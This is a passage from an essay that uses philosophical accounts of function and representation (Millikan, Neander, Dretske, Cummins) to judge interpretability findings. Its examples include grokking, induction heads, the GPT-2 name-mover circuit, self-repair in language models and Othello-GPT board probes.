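In the two-weight example, the second weight hurt. But both weights rose by the same amount, so one can also describe the step as a single move along the diagonal on which they rise together, and on this description no part of the network hurt. The slope of the loss along that diagonal is (−2 + 0.5)/√2, or about −1.06, and the move is about 0.141 long. Their product, −0.15, is the entire improvement. The other diagonal, on which one weight rises as the other falls, contributed nothing because the network did not move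 along it.

The finding that nearly half the weights hurt is therefore partly a result of dividing the network into weights. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) instead assign credit to the directions in which the loss curves most sharply, separately for each training example. In a model that learned to add three-digit numbers, they grouped examples whose loss fell at similar times and found that the groups corresponded to digit position. When they looked at individual directions, they also found a group of examples that required carrying a one. A direction can thus have a describable job even if no single weight does.

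A neuron can have more than one function, just as a mouth is for both eating and breathing. Suppose that strengthening a neuron would change the loss by −0.3 through its effect on French text and by +0.1 through its effect on computer code. The sum is −0.2, so training strengthens the neuron because of its effect on French, and its effect on code is a by-product. If both numbers were negative, the neuron would have two functions. It is harder to decide whether a single neuron is the right thing to examine, because the detection of French may be a pattern across hundreds of neurons, each of which does many other things.

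Researchers in developmental interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as studying the training process itself, have tried to identify the units from data. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) counts any subset of the weights as a component. It estimates how small changes to each component would affect the prediction of each token, then looks for tokens to which the components respond in similar ways. In a model with 16 heads, this method found a known circuit for copying repeated text and a previously unnoticed structure for predicting spaces and line breaks. But over 95% of the variation lay along one dimension, which mostly reflected whether the heads as a whole favoured or opposed a token. The differences between the heads' jobs made up a small part of the measurement. The model also had only 3 million weights, and *Towards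 Spectroscopy* (2026) describes the method's earlier results as limited to very small language models.

The choice of unit affects what a claim about function means, but it doesn't make the claim arbitrary. A heart has a function, and so do its valves. Once someone has specified a component and an effect, it is a factual question whether training kept the component because of that effect.

### Parts that were useful for a while

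The best-understood case of a part that lost its usefulness comes from a one-layer network that Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained for *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Its task was to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 50 is 37. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training pair right but almost every other pair wrong. After about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, it began to get the other pairs right too. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

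The finished network turns each number into an angle at each of five frequencies and adds the angles. At frequency 14, for example, each increase of 1 turns the angle by 14/113 of a full circle. Nanda and colleagues measured the loss throughout training with these five frequencies removed, and again with only these five kept. Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorised the training pairs and did not use the frequencies. From then until epoch 9,400, the rotation circuit grew, although performance on unseen pairs hardly changed. The memorising parts disappeared between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, and the network only then succeeded on unseen pairs.

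The memorising parts met the criterion. They lowered the loss by giving the right answers to particular pairs, and training strengthened them because of this. They disappeared because of weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction at each step. The fraction here was 0.1%, so a weight affected only by decay would fall to 37% of its original size after 1,000 steps and below 1% after 5,000.

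In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) explained why the gradient did not preserve the memorising parts. The rotation circuit produces equally confident answers with smaller weights, so weight decay favours it. Memorising needs larger weights with each extra pair, while rotation does not, so memorising should need smaller weights than rotation when the training set is small enough. They tested this prediction by taking networks that had already generalised and training them further on part of the same data. Below a certain training-set size, accuracy on the omitted pairs fell to nearly zero, and that size did not depend on the strength of the weight decay. Near that size, at least 6 of 200 new networks settled on a mixture of the two methods.

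The rotation circuit still gave the right answer for every remaining training pair when it lost out. To be kept, it also had to lower a total loss that included a penalty on large weights. Parts of one network were clearly competing for something limited, which Garson's definition of function requires. Such competition is generally hard to find in gradient descent. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their account is incomplete, because other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay.

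Weight decay makes it harder to dismiss some patterns as remnants of early training. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, the layer that encodes the numbers contained a sixth frequency, which the later layers barely used. Training lasted 40,000 epochs, and weight decay would have erased an unused pattern long before the end, so something must have kept renewing this one. Either the sixth frequency has a small function that the analysis missed, or it is a by-product of something else that training maintained.

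A part may also change what it does during training. An induction head copies repeated text. If "Mrs Dalloway" appeared earlier and the text now reads "Mrs", the head makes "Dalloway" more likely. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with heads that encode which task the examples in a prompt illustrate, and found that many of the task-encoding heads had started out as induction heads. Philosophers introduced the rule that only recent selection counts to deal with vestigial parts such as the emu's wings. For the heads that changed, this rule gives the sensible result that their function is now to encode the task, even though copying explains how they got started.

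### Changing what training rewards

Watching a part develop does not show why training kept it. For that, researchers have to change the training.

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, did this with BERT, a language model that learns to fill in hidden words. Some of its heads connect words that are grammatically related, such as a verb and its object. These heads appear abruptly, and shortly afterwards the model gets much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss that penalised attention between grammatically related words, or rewarded it. The results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three runs, were:

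| Attention to grammatical relations | Loss on hidden words | Score on grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Penalizing the attention pattern made the models worse at grammar, which is good evidence that the pattern contributes to grammatical ability. But rewarding the pattern did not improve grammar and made the models considerably worse in other ways. Suppressing it briefly at the start of training led to a slightly lower loss, perhaps because the model first learned something else that the pattern would have prevented it from learning, though this advantage faded in longer runs.

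A penalty that suppresses a structure shows what a network does without it, but not which of the structure's effects led training to keep it. Grammatically related words are often neighbours that predict each other well, as in "football match", so training might have kept these heads because they exploit common word pairs, with grammar as a by-product. A more direct test is to withhold the reward for one particular effect and see whether the structure still forms.

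Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, studied induction heads by training two models of a billion weights from the same random starting point on the same text. For one model, they excluded from the loss every token that it could have predicted by copying from earlier in the passage, which was 31.7% of all tokens. These tokens stayed in the model's input, but it wasn't trained to predict them. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads became strong at finding the earlier occurrence of a repeated token, compared with only one in the other model.

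Because leaving out a third of the tokens might have harmed any ability, Şahin and colleagues trained a third model as a control, with the same number of tokens left out at random. After 5,000 steps, they tested all three models on repeated strings of random tokens. The ordinary model predicted 93.7% correctly and the control 93.5%, but the model that got no credit for copying predicted only 13.3%. The main comparison used a single random starting point, though two further runs showed similar trends. This is close to a direct test of the second condition. Most of these heads don't form unless the model gets credit for copying, so copying is their function.

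The same experiment helps separate that function from an effect that seemed to accompany it, the ability of language models to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, such as naming capitals after seeing "Greece: Athens". This ability improves at about the time induction heads appear, and researchers had proposed that the heads were responsible for much of it. But the model with almost no induction heads acquired it too. Across 34 tasks that required new answers, that model averaged 19.5% against the ordinary model's 20.6%. When the examples never contained the right answer, it scored higher, 22.1% against 15.1%.

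Other studies have changed how much copying there is for attention heads to do. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), networks with a built-in copying head copied better than ordinary networks and formed far fewer induction heads. The criterion predicts this because the built-in head leaves little error for other heads to reduce. *Patterning* (2026) develops a method for calculating which changes to the training data will produce a chosen internal structure. Şahin and colleagues report that this method could speed up, delay or prevent the formation of the induction circuit in a very small model by giving some tokens more weight than others.

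Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, instead added copying work by mixing strings of 20 random tokens and their repetitions into ordinary text. Induction heads became more active, but the models did not get consistently better at learning from examples in the prompt. Removing the most active induction heads did the most damage in models that had seen only ordinary text. Sabry and Belz conclude that training can produce a mechanism without making the network depend on it, and they raise the possibility that such a mechanism is a redundant by-product. The mechanism does seem redundant, but a redundant part can still have a function, as a second kidney does in filtering blood. Copying lowered the loss on the added strings, which is presumably why the heads did more of it, so the mechanism does not seem to be a by-product.

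Another experiment used strings followed by their reversals to encourage heads that copy backwards, but almost no backward copying developed. Rewarding a behavior therefore doesn't guarantee a component that performs it, because gradient descent has to be able to reach such a component from the model's current weights.

### Tendencies left over from the random start

Some induction-like behaviour remained without credit for copying. To see where it came from, Şahin and colleagues took the output of an early layer from the ordinary model at step 5,000, which carried information about the preceding token, and fed it into the network as it was before training. The highest score for finding repeated tokens rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads that responded most were among the top five at this task at the end of ordinary training. Two of the top three heads in the model without copying credit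 also responded.

These heads seem to have had a slight tendency, by chance, to match repeated tokens from the start. Both models began with the same weights, which makes the comparison useful. Ordinary training amplified the tendency because it helped with copying, so in that model it became a function. In the other model, whatever remained of it was a leftover or a by-product of some other use. Of the ten heads that matched best in that model, six made the repeated token less likely, compared with two in the ordinary model.

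Chance also seems to affect which parts acquire a function in the clock-arithmetic networks. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the frequencies that emerge to a "lottery ticket mechanism", in which training amplifies features that happened to start in a favourable position. If so, the network uses one frequency rather than another by chance, but keeps it because of its effect on the loss.

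### Saphra's argument

Naomi Saphra, who worked on both the BERT and the carrying studies, argues in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) that a striking structure in a finished network may not have the use it appears to have. It may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, or a side effect of training that never had a use. She compares researchers who explain a structure by its apparent use to Europeans who once saw a bird feeding a cuckoo chick and believed that the cuckoo's egg was an honour, because it let the bird show hospitality. She recommends repeating any analysis of such a structure on versions of the network saved during training.

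Her best example is from a 2025 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*. Image classifiers contain neurons that respond strongly to a single category, such as cats, but performance improved when researchers prevented such neurons from forming. This shows that the network doesn't need them, but it doesn't quite show that they have no function, because gradient descent changes the weights only in small steps. A neuron may have lowered the loss at every stage and still have kept the network from reaching a better solution, as the grammatical attention in BERT may have done early on.

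The memorising parts of the clock-arithmetic network also support Saphra's view. At epoch 9,000 the network still failed on unseen pairs, so anyone who judged it by its performance would have missed a nearly complete rotation circuit. But Nanda and colleagues knew what to look for in the earlier stages only because they had first worked out how the finished network did the sum.

Induction heads fit Saphra's view less well. Researchers had said that these heads are for copying, largely on the basis of what the heads do, and withholding the reward for copying supported this claim. The broader claim that the heads bring about the general ability to learn from examples held up badly, and much of the evidence for it was that the two appeared together during training. Saphra recommends this kind of evidence in the interview, on the grounds that a structure and the ability it supports should arise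 at the same time, but timing can evidently mislead. She allows for this in her essay, where she writes that causal claims require interventions, and that people knew what eyes and hearts were for long before anyone knew about evolution.

So a part's present usefulness is a reasonable first guess at its function, but it is a mistake to treat that guess as an explanation of why the part is there. Researchers avoid this mistake if they make only a causal-role claim, which describes what a head now contributes to some ability without explaining why the head is there.

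## What experiments on a finished network can show about function

Researchers assign roles to the parts of a finished network by watching when a part is active, removing it, or replacing its activation with one from another input.

### Watching, removing and swapping

A researcher usually starts by running many inputs through the network and collecting those that make a component most active. This shows only what activates the component. For example, if a neuron in an image classifier responds mainly to pictures with curves, it is natural to call it a curve detector. Responding to curves isn't enough to give the neuron a function, even in Cummins's sense, because the rest of the network may not use the neuron.

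Researchers use ablation, or removing a component, to test whether it makes a difference. The crudest method sets the component's output to zero, but this can itself disrupt the network because later layers may depend on the output's average level. Many researchers therefore replace the output with its average over a set of similar inputs. For example, if a head always signals that a name comes next and also signals which name, its average output keeps the first piece of information but not the second. If the network gets worse at a task after the replacement, the head was contributing to that task, as a causal-role claim requires.

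Activation patching can show what a component contributes. Researchers run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", store one component's activation, and insert it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model outputs "Paris", the component can carry the information that determines the city. Path patching refines this method by sending the substituted activation only along chosen routes and holding the other attention heads at their original outputs, which isolates the effect of one component on another.

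### The name-copying circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used these methods in *Interpretability in the Wild* to find the name mover heads. They generated sentences from 15 templates, each of which names two people and then repeats one of the names, as in the example of Mary, John and the drink. For each sentence, they subtracted the wrong name's logit in GPT-2 small from the right name's. Logits are the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name, and the right name scored higher in 99.3% of sentences.

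They then worked backwards from the network's output. They replaced each head's output with its output on a similar sentence with three unrelated names, and measured how far the logit difference fell. Three heads near the end of the network had the largest effect. These heads attended mainly to the right name, and they also copied names in general. When Wang and colleagues simulated what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name, that name was among the top five tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

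The same procedure showed which heads guide the name movers, and which heads inform those in turn. The whole circuit has 26 heads:

| Head type | Number | What it does in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Records which word came before each word |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", finds the first |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", finds the word after the first |
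| S-inhibition | 4 | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Copies "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lowers the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copies names if the name movers are missing |

The S-inhibition heads pass on both the position of the repeated name and its identity. To separate these signals, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from altered sentences. The results roughly fitted a simple sum:

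logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × identity

Each signal counts as 1 when it is correct and −1 when it is reversed. With both reversed, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, so the model's output favored "John" almost as strongly as it had favored "Mary".

In that experiment, the name movers attended to "John" and copied it. They were still copying the name the earlier heads directed them to, so they were no more defective than a healthy heart with little blood to pump. A name mover that copies "John" may therefore still be performing its function, even though the model's answer is wrong.

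The account, in which the model works by excluding the repeated name, also predicted that the model would make more errors when both names appear twice. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to the middle of the passage, and the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence instead mentioned John, the name already repeated, the rate was 0.4%.

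### Heads that take over

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun to write the correct name. They chose eight of these that were not otherwise part of the circuit and called them backup name movers. Before the removal, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, while the others did various things, such as copying both names equally.

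The circuit on its own achieved 87% of the full model's logit difference. But a complete circuit should also respond as the full model does when researchers remove the same heads from both. For some combinations of heads, the two differed by as much as 3.09, so the circuit was missing a good deal even though it included the backup heads.

The backup heads may not be for backing up. Under the criterion for components, that is their function only if taking over from missing name movers lowered the loss during training. Ordinary training doesn't remove heads, so the backup heads would have had little chance to take over. Wang and colleagues suggested that the explanation was dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each training step. With dropout, a head that could take over would have lowered the loss whenever the name movers were off, and backing up could have become its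 function.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-weight model trained without dropout, which they tested on 1,209 factual prompts. They compared each layer's direct effect, which is its own contribution to the score of the most likely token, with the total effect of removing it, which includes the reactions of later layers. On most prompts and in most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer should also disrupt the later layers that depend on it. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later layers offset about 70% of the fall in the score.

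So self-repair doesn't require dropout, although dropout may still have helped to produce the backup heads in GPT-2 small. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent itself sometimes breaks parts of a network. If so, parts that can take over for broken ones would be useful in any training, with or without dropout. The work on loss change allocation found that many weights move the wrong way at each step, but these small errors are much less serious than the failure of a whole layer.

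### What self-repair consists of

Much self-repair occurs because a later component stops counteracting the removed one, not because another part takes over its work. McGrath and colleagues found that late blocks of neurons tend to lower the score of the likeliest token, and lower it less when an earlier layer stops raising it. Suppose an early component raises a score by 1 and a later one responds by lowering it by 0.7. Removing the first component also removes the response, so the score falls by only 0.3, as if 70% of the damage had been repaired. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the name task to the two negative name movers, which work in this way. The backup heads instead attend more to the name once the name movers are gone.

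Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied several families of models on ordinary text and found a source of self-repair that training did not create. Before computing the final scores, the network divides its activations by their overall size. Suppose the activations have a strength of 3 in the direction of the right name, including 1 from a single head, and a strength of 4 in an unrelated direction. Their size is 5, so the name scores 3/5, or 0.6. If the size stayed at 5 when the head was removed, the score would fall to 2/5, or 0.4. But the size also falls, to about 4.47, so the score is about 0.45. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling explains up to around 30% of self-repair on average. The rescaling is a fixed step in the network's design, so the repair it produces is a side effect.

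Rushing and Nanda also found that the backup heads move names in ordinary text, with nothing removed. On the test sentences, the backup heads began moving names when they were given the input that the name movers normally receive. One explanation is that each layer improves a running guess at the answer, and a head that has moved a name leaves a signal that later heads need not do it again. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge some evidence against this as a general account. For example, induction heads don't seem to have backups.

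Still, their findings make it more likely that the backup heads are for moving names. The backup heads already move names in other text, and removing the name movers only lets them do the same on the test sentences, as one kidney filters more blood after surgeons remove the other. Taking over could be a further function of the backup heads if the name movers often failed on the training text, because a head that compensated would then have lowered the loss. Experiments on the finished model don't show how often the name movers failed in training.

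### A patch that works through a dormant pathway

Compensation can make ablation understate what a component does. Patching can make the opposite error, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed with a network small enough to check by hand. The network turns a number x into three activations, (x, 0, x), and then computes

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

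The output always equals x. The first activation varies with the input but can't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, because it is 0 for every input. Only the third contributes to the output.

Now suppose someone runs the network on the input 1 and patches in the value from the input 5 along the direction in which the first two activations rise equally. The first activation differs by 4 between the two inputs and the second doesn't differ, so the patch adds 2 to each. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output the network gives for the input 5, but the patch produces it through a pathway that the network never uses.

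Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. They searched a block of neurons between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers for the direction that best controlled the position signal. Patching this direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%. But patching the whole block increased it by 8%, and patching the direction without the part that later layers cannot read reduced it by only 13.5%. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. By contrast, a direction in the main stream of activations, to which every head adds its output, passed the same checks. Patching it reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, or 127.5% without the part that the name movers cannot read.

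Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling such effects illusions. They show that removing the unreadable part can also discredit a good direction. In the small network, the third activation alone carries the input to the output, but its direction, (0, 0, 1), contains a part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), that cancels out in the output. Without that part, the patch from 5 to 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. They also note that the patch in GPT-2 small changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They would treat a clear example, if someone found one, as a fact about how the network's representations are arranged.

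The removal test is indeed unreliable on its own. Makelov and colleagues had already addressed the point about the 4.2%, arguing that three components with effects this size could together change the answer. The result with random weights matters more to the question of function. Training did not produce those weights, so it can't have kept them for carrying the position of a name. If a patch can succeed with random weights, its success elsewhere is not evidence of a proper function.

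The dormant direction can change the answer, but it does not normally contribute to it. Even when a component does normally contribute, that contribution may not be what the component is for. Induction heads supply position information in the name task, but withholding credit for copying showed that most of them form because they copy. Ablation can't show whether training also kept them for supplying positions. A component also may not be doing what it is for when it is tested. The backup heads are probably for moving names, but they do little of this on the test sentences while the name movers are working.

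### How reliable role assignments are

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measure how often standard methods miss backups. They prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component if researchers only measure components one at a time in the intact model. Their method measures the effect of removing each head both with the name movers present and with them gone, then ranks the heads by how much the effect grows.

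In GPT-2 small, this method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model managed 67%, and guessing would give 50%. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the first method's score fell to 40%, so general disruption doesn't explain the result. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

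Adding the heads that the method found to an incomplete version of the circuit reduced its incompleteness score from 0.47 to 0.24, leaving about half the gap. The method also completed circuits better than random additions did in eight other models, but it needs a known set of primary heads to start from. Researchers can be fairly confident that the name movers contribute to the name task, because several kinds of test support this. They should be much less confident that a component has no role in a task, or that a circuit contains every component that has one.

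### Mechanistic explanation

The new mechanists, a group of philosophers of science, describe explanation in biology in similar terms. On their view, explaining a phenomenon means finding the parts that produce it, what each part does and how the parts fit together. They take a part's function to be its role in the mechanism. Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* applies this view to neural networks and describes how researchers discover their mechanisms. Researchers divide an ability into simpler operations, match the operations to parts of the network, and sometimes rebuild the mechanism to check that they have understood it.

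In Rabiza's example of rebuilding, OpenAI researchers worked out how an image classifier detects curves, then set the weights of a blank network by hand to do the same. The handmade detectors closely resembled the trained ones. This is strong evidence about how the trained detectors work, but not about what they are for, because the handmade detectors play the same causal roles even though no training process kept them for what they do.

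The roles also depend on which phenomenon the researchers choose to explain. In the name task, the negative name movers only make the answer worse, but Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads reduce the loss overall by making the model less confident when it might be wrong. Suppose there are only two possible names, and the heads lower the probability of the favoured one from 0.99 to 0.90. This raises the loss by about 0.10 when the favoured name is right and lowers it by about 2.3 when it is wrong. The heads would reduce the average loss if the favoured name were wrong more than about one time in 25. The favoured name is wrong much less often than that on the test sentences, but ordinary text may well be harder.

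Rabiza also describes networks as "teleofunctional mechanisms", meaning mechanisms with a purpose. But that purpose is computing, and people assign it to the system as a whole. It does not show what training kept any particular head for.

### From causal role to proper function

Ablation and patching can show that a component contributes to an ability, and often how. To show that this contribution is the component's proper function, researchers also need evidence that training kept the component because of it. Fifteen templates are a small and unusual sample of the text GPT-2 small learned from, so a sensible next step is to remove the heads on ordinary text and see which predictions get worse. The remaining evidence has to come from training itself, above all from changing what it rewards.

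To test what the backup heads are for, researchers could train several models from the same starting weights. They would train the first normally, without dropout, and the second with its name movers switched off at random once these had formed. If the backup heads are for taking over from the name movers, they should be much stronger in the second model. If they are for moving names, they should form in both models, but not in a third that is not rewarded for predicting names it could have copied.

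## When a component's function is to represent something

Some components seem to have the job of tracking something. If a state inside a network is supposed to record which player holds a square on a game board, it has content, and it is in error when it records one player but the other holds the square. A name mover head also has a function, but the copying it does is neither true nor false.

### Why carrying information is not enough

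Smoke carries information about fire because the two reliably go together. The philosopher Fred Dretske defined this idea strictly, saying that a state R indicates a condition C if C holds and, given R and certain background conditions, the probability of C is 1. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that information in this sense rules out misrepresentation. If a theatre's smoke machine produces smoke without fire, that smoke doesn't indicate fire.

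On a looser definition, a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and believes that there is a cat. If beliefs of this type represent whatever causes them, then Joan's belief means "a cat or a small fox", and it is true. No belief could then be mistaken, because whatever caused it would be part of what it represents. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, and it also arises for a neuron that responds mostly to cats and occasionally to foxes.

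Teleosemantic theories explain misrepresentation by appealing to functions. A heart has the function of pumping even when it isn't pumping, and a state can likewise have the function of carrying information about cats even when a fox sets it off. This function comes from the state's history, in which another mechanism used the state and succeeded because cats were present.

### Millikan, Neander and Dretske

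Teleosemantic theories disagree about which part of a component's history determines what it represents. For example, training preserved certain patterns of activity in AlexNet because they led to the label "panda", and one of those patterns might respond to a white face with black patches around the eyes.

For Millikan, a representation stands between a mechanism that produces it and one that uses it, which selection or learning has fitted to each other. Its content is the condition it must correspond to, by some systematic rule, for the mechanism that uses it to do its job in the way that explains why that mechanism survived. For example, when a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving helps them only if there is danger at that place and time, so that is what the splash means, even if many splashes are false alarms. Similarly, when AlexNet's later layers use an activation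 pattern to label a picture "panda", the label is right only if the picture shows a panda, so that is what the pattern means.

Neander ties the content of a sensory state to the mechanism that produces it. Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things, which are usually food. Millikan holds that the signal in the frog's brain means food, because the frog's feeding mechanism needs food. Neander replies that frogs' eyes have never been sensitive to nutritional value, so selection can't have favoured them for responding to it. She concludes that the signal means something small, dark and moving. It doesn't mean a certain pattern of light, because selection favoured responding to the light only as a means of responding to the thing that reflected it. By this reasoning, the pattern in AlexNet means that the picture shows a white face with black patches.

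In Dretske's theory, an internal indicator gains the function of indicating something when learning recruits it to control behaviour because it indicates that thing. He saw a difficulty in marine bacteria whose tiny internal magnets point them towards magnetic north, which leads them down to the oxygen-free mud they need. A bar magnet can lead them up to their deaths, but it is unclear whether the internal magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free water or only magnetic north, in which case they misrepresented nothing. Dretske proposed that a creature has determinate content only if it can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, though he later seems to have dropped this as a general requirement. AlexNet could learn new signs of pandas during training, but the finished network has a fixed set.

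| Account | Content of the pattern | A dog dyed to look like a panda | Visual noise that sets off the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | The picture shows a panda | Error | Error |
| Neander | The picture shows a white face with black patches | Correct | Error |
| Dretske | Either of these, depending on what training recruited it to indicate | Unsettled | Error |

Millikan's version fits gradient descent best, because a gradient step changes the weights behind a state according to what later layers do with it. Her version also doesn't require the state to have been a perfect indicator, which few states in a network are. Neander's objection still has some force, since training can't have kept the pattern for telling pandas from dyed dogs if the pattern never told them apart. If Millikan is right, the pattern misrepresents the dog even though nothing in the network has malfunctioned,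 since the earlier layers responded to the face as training had shaped them to.

### Harding's tests

Most of these theories share some requirements, which Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned into tests for language models. A pattern of activations represents a property of the input, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, if:

1. the activations carry information about the property,
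2. the system uses this information to perform its task, and
3. the activations can, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

The test for information is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict the property from the activations. The probe's average loss on new sentences sets a lower limit on the information:

information ≥ uncertainty about the property − probe's loss

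If singular and plural nouns are equally common, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a given noun is singular or plural. A probe that predicts this from the activations with a loss of 0.2 bits then shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about it.

To test whether a model uses information about grammatical number, researchers alter its activations so that probes can no longer tell singular from plural, while leaving other information intact. If the model uses the information, its verbs should then agree with their subjects less often. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. Removing the information about number should bring these closer to 50% each. If the model instead switched to "was" and "were" in the same 99-to-1 ratio, the alteration would have disturbed something other than number.

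The test for misrepresentation uses inputs that the model gets wrong. In one of Harding's invented examples, BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the relevant activations to mark "waltzes" as a noun should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the third criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain success and failure on their own. It also objects that tying representation to a particular task makes the resulting claims less general. The first objection is reasonable as advice about diagnosis, since any state that later layers rely on can presumably cause errors in them. But calling a state mistaken requires some standard of success, and so some task. Harding stipulates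 the task, which is enough for a causal-role claim, but if the state's proper function is to represent something, the standard has to come from training.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known application of such tests is to a network that learned the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore shows which squares are occupied, but working out who holds them takes some computation.

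Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the eight-layer network on 20 million random legal games. It received only lists of moves, such as "E3", not the rules or a picture of the board, and learned to predict the next move. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. It hadn't simply memorised games, because a version trained without games that began with one of the four opening moves still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

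Li and colleagues then trained probes to report whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of the activations, were wrong on more than 20% of squares. Probes with an extra layer were wrong on as few as 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. But a more complex probe may do some of the computation itself, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the probe, not the network, computed the state of the board.

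In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) largely answered this worry by instead training linear probes to classify whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6%. This way of recording the board suits the task because the rule for legal moves is the same for both players.

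High accuracy can still be misleading if much of the board is easy to guess. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares the probes with predictions from a summary of the game that ignores changes of colour. Only accuracy above this baseline is evidence that the network tracks these changes. This evidence is also strongest when the probes distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's.

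### Changing a square

To test whether the network used the board states, Li and colleagues altered its activations until the probe's output showed a different owner for one square. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves included and legal moves missed as mistakes. Across 1,000 positions, the average number of mistakes fell from 2.68 without the alteration to 0.12 with it. In another 1,000 positions, which no legal game can reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. They had to alter several layers because, when they changed one, the next tended to restore the square's original state.

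Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding a single direction to the activations at each layer. Mistakes fell from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's owner, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased a disc. Altering every layer may be more than is necessary, and patches can work through pathways a network doesn't normally use, but such a pathway would be unlikely to produce the right legal moves for boards the network had never encountered. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as first updating its record of the board and then using it to predict legal moves. The second step provides the user that Millikan's theory requires.

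There is also good reason to think that training kept the board states because they record the board. Suppose ten moves are legal and equally likely. The best prediction gives each a probability of 0.1, for an average loss of 2.30. If the network has one square wrong, it might give 0.09 to an illegal move and 0.01 to one of the legal moves, which would raise the average loss to 2.53. Training would then favour weights that get the square right. Withholding this reward, as Şahin and colleagues did for copying, would test the claim directly.

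On Millikan's account, then, the state for E6 is about who holds E6, because the later layers depend on that information being correct. Neander's account gives a less obvious answer, because a position results from the moves and doesn't cause them, so the state may be responding only to a complicated feature of the list of moves. This is a small instance of the question of whether models trained on text represent anything outside that text.

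The board states don't fully explain the network's play. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often had the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the full board. Late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves, simpler rules may be enough. Changing a square still reduced mistakes from 1.99 to 0.11 in the second half of the game, so the network seems to use the board alongside any simpler rules.

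### Looking for natural errors

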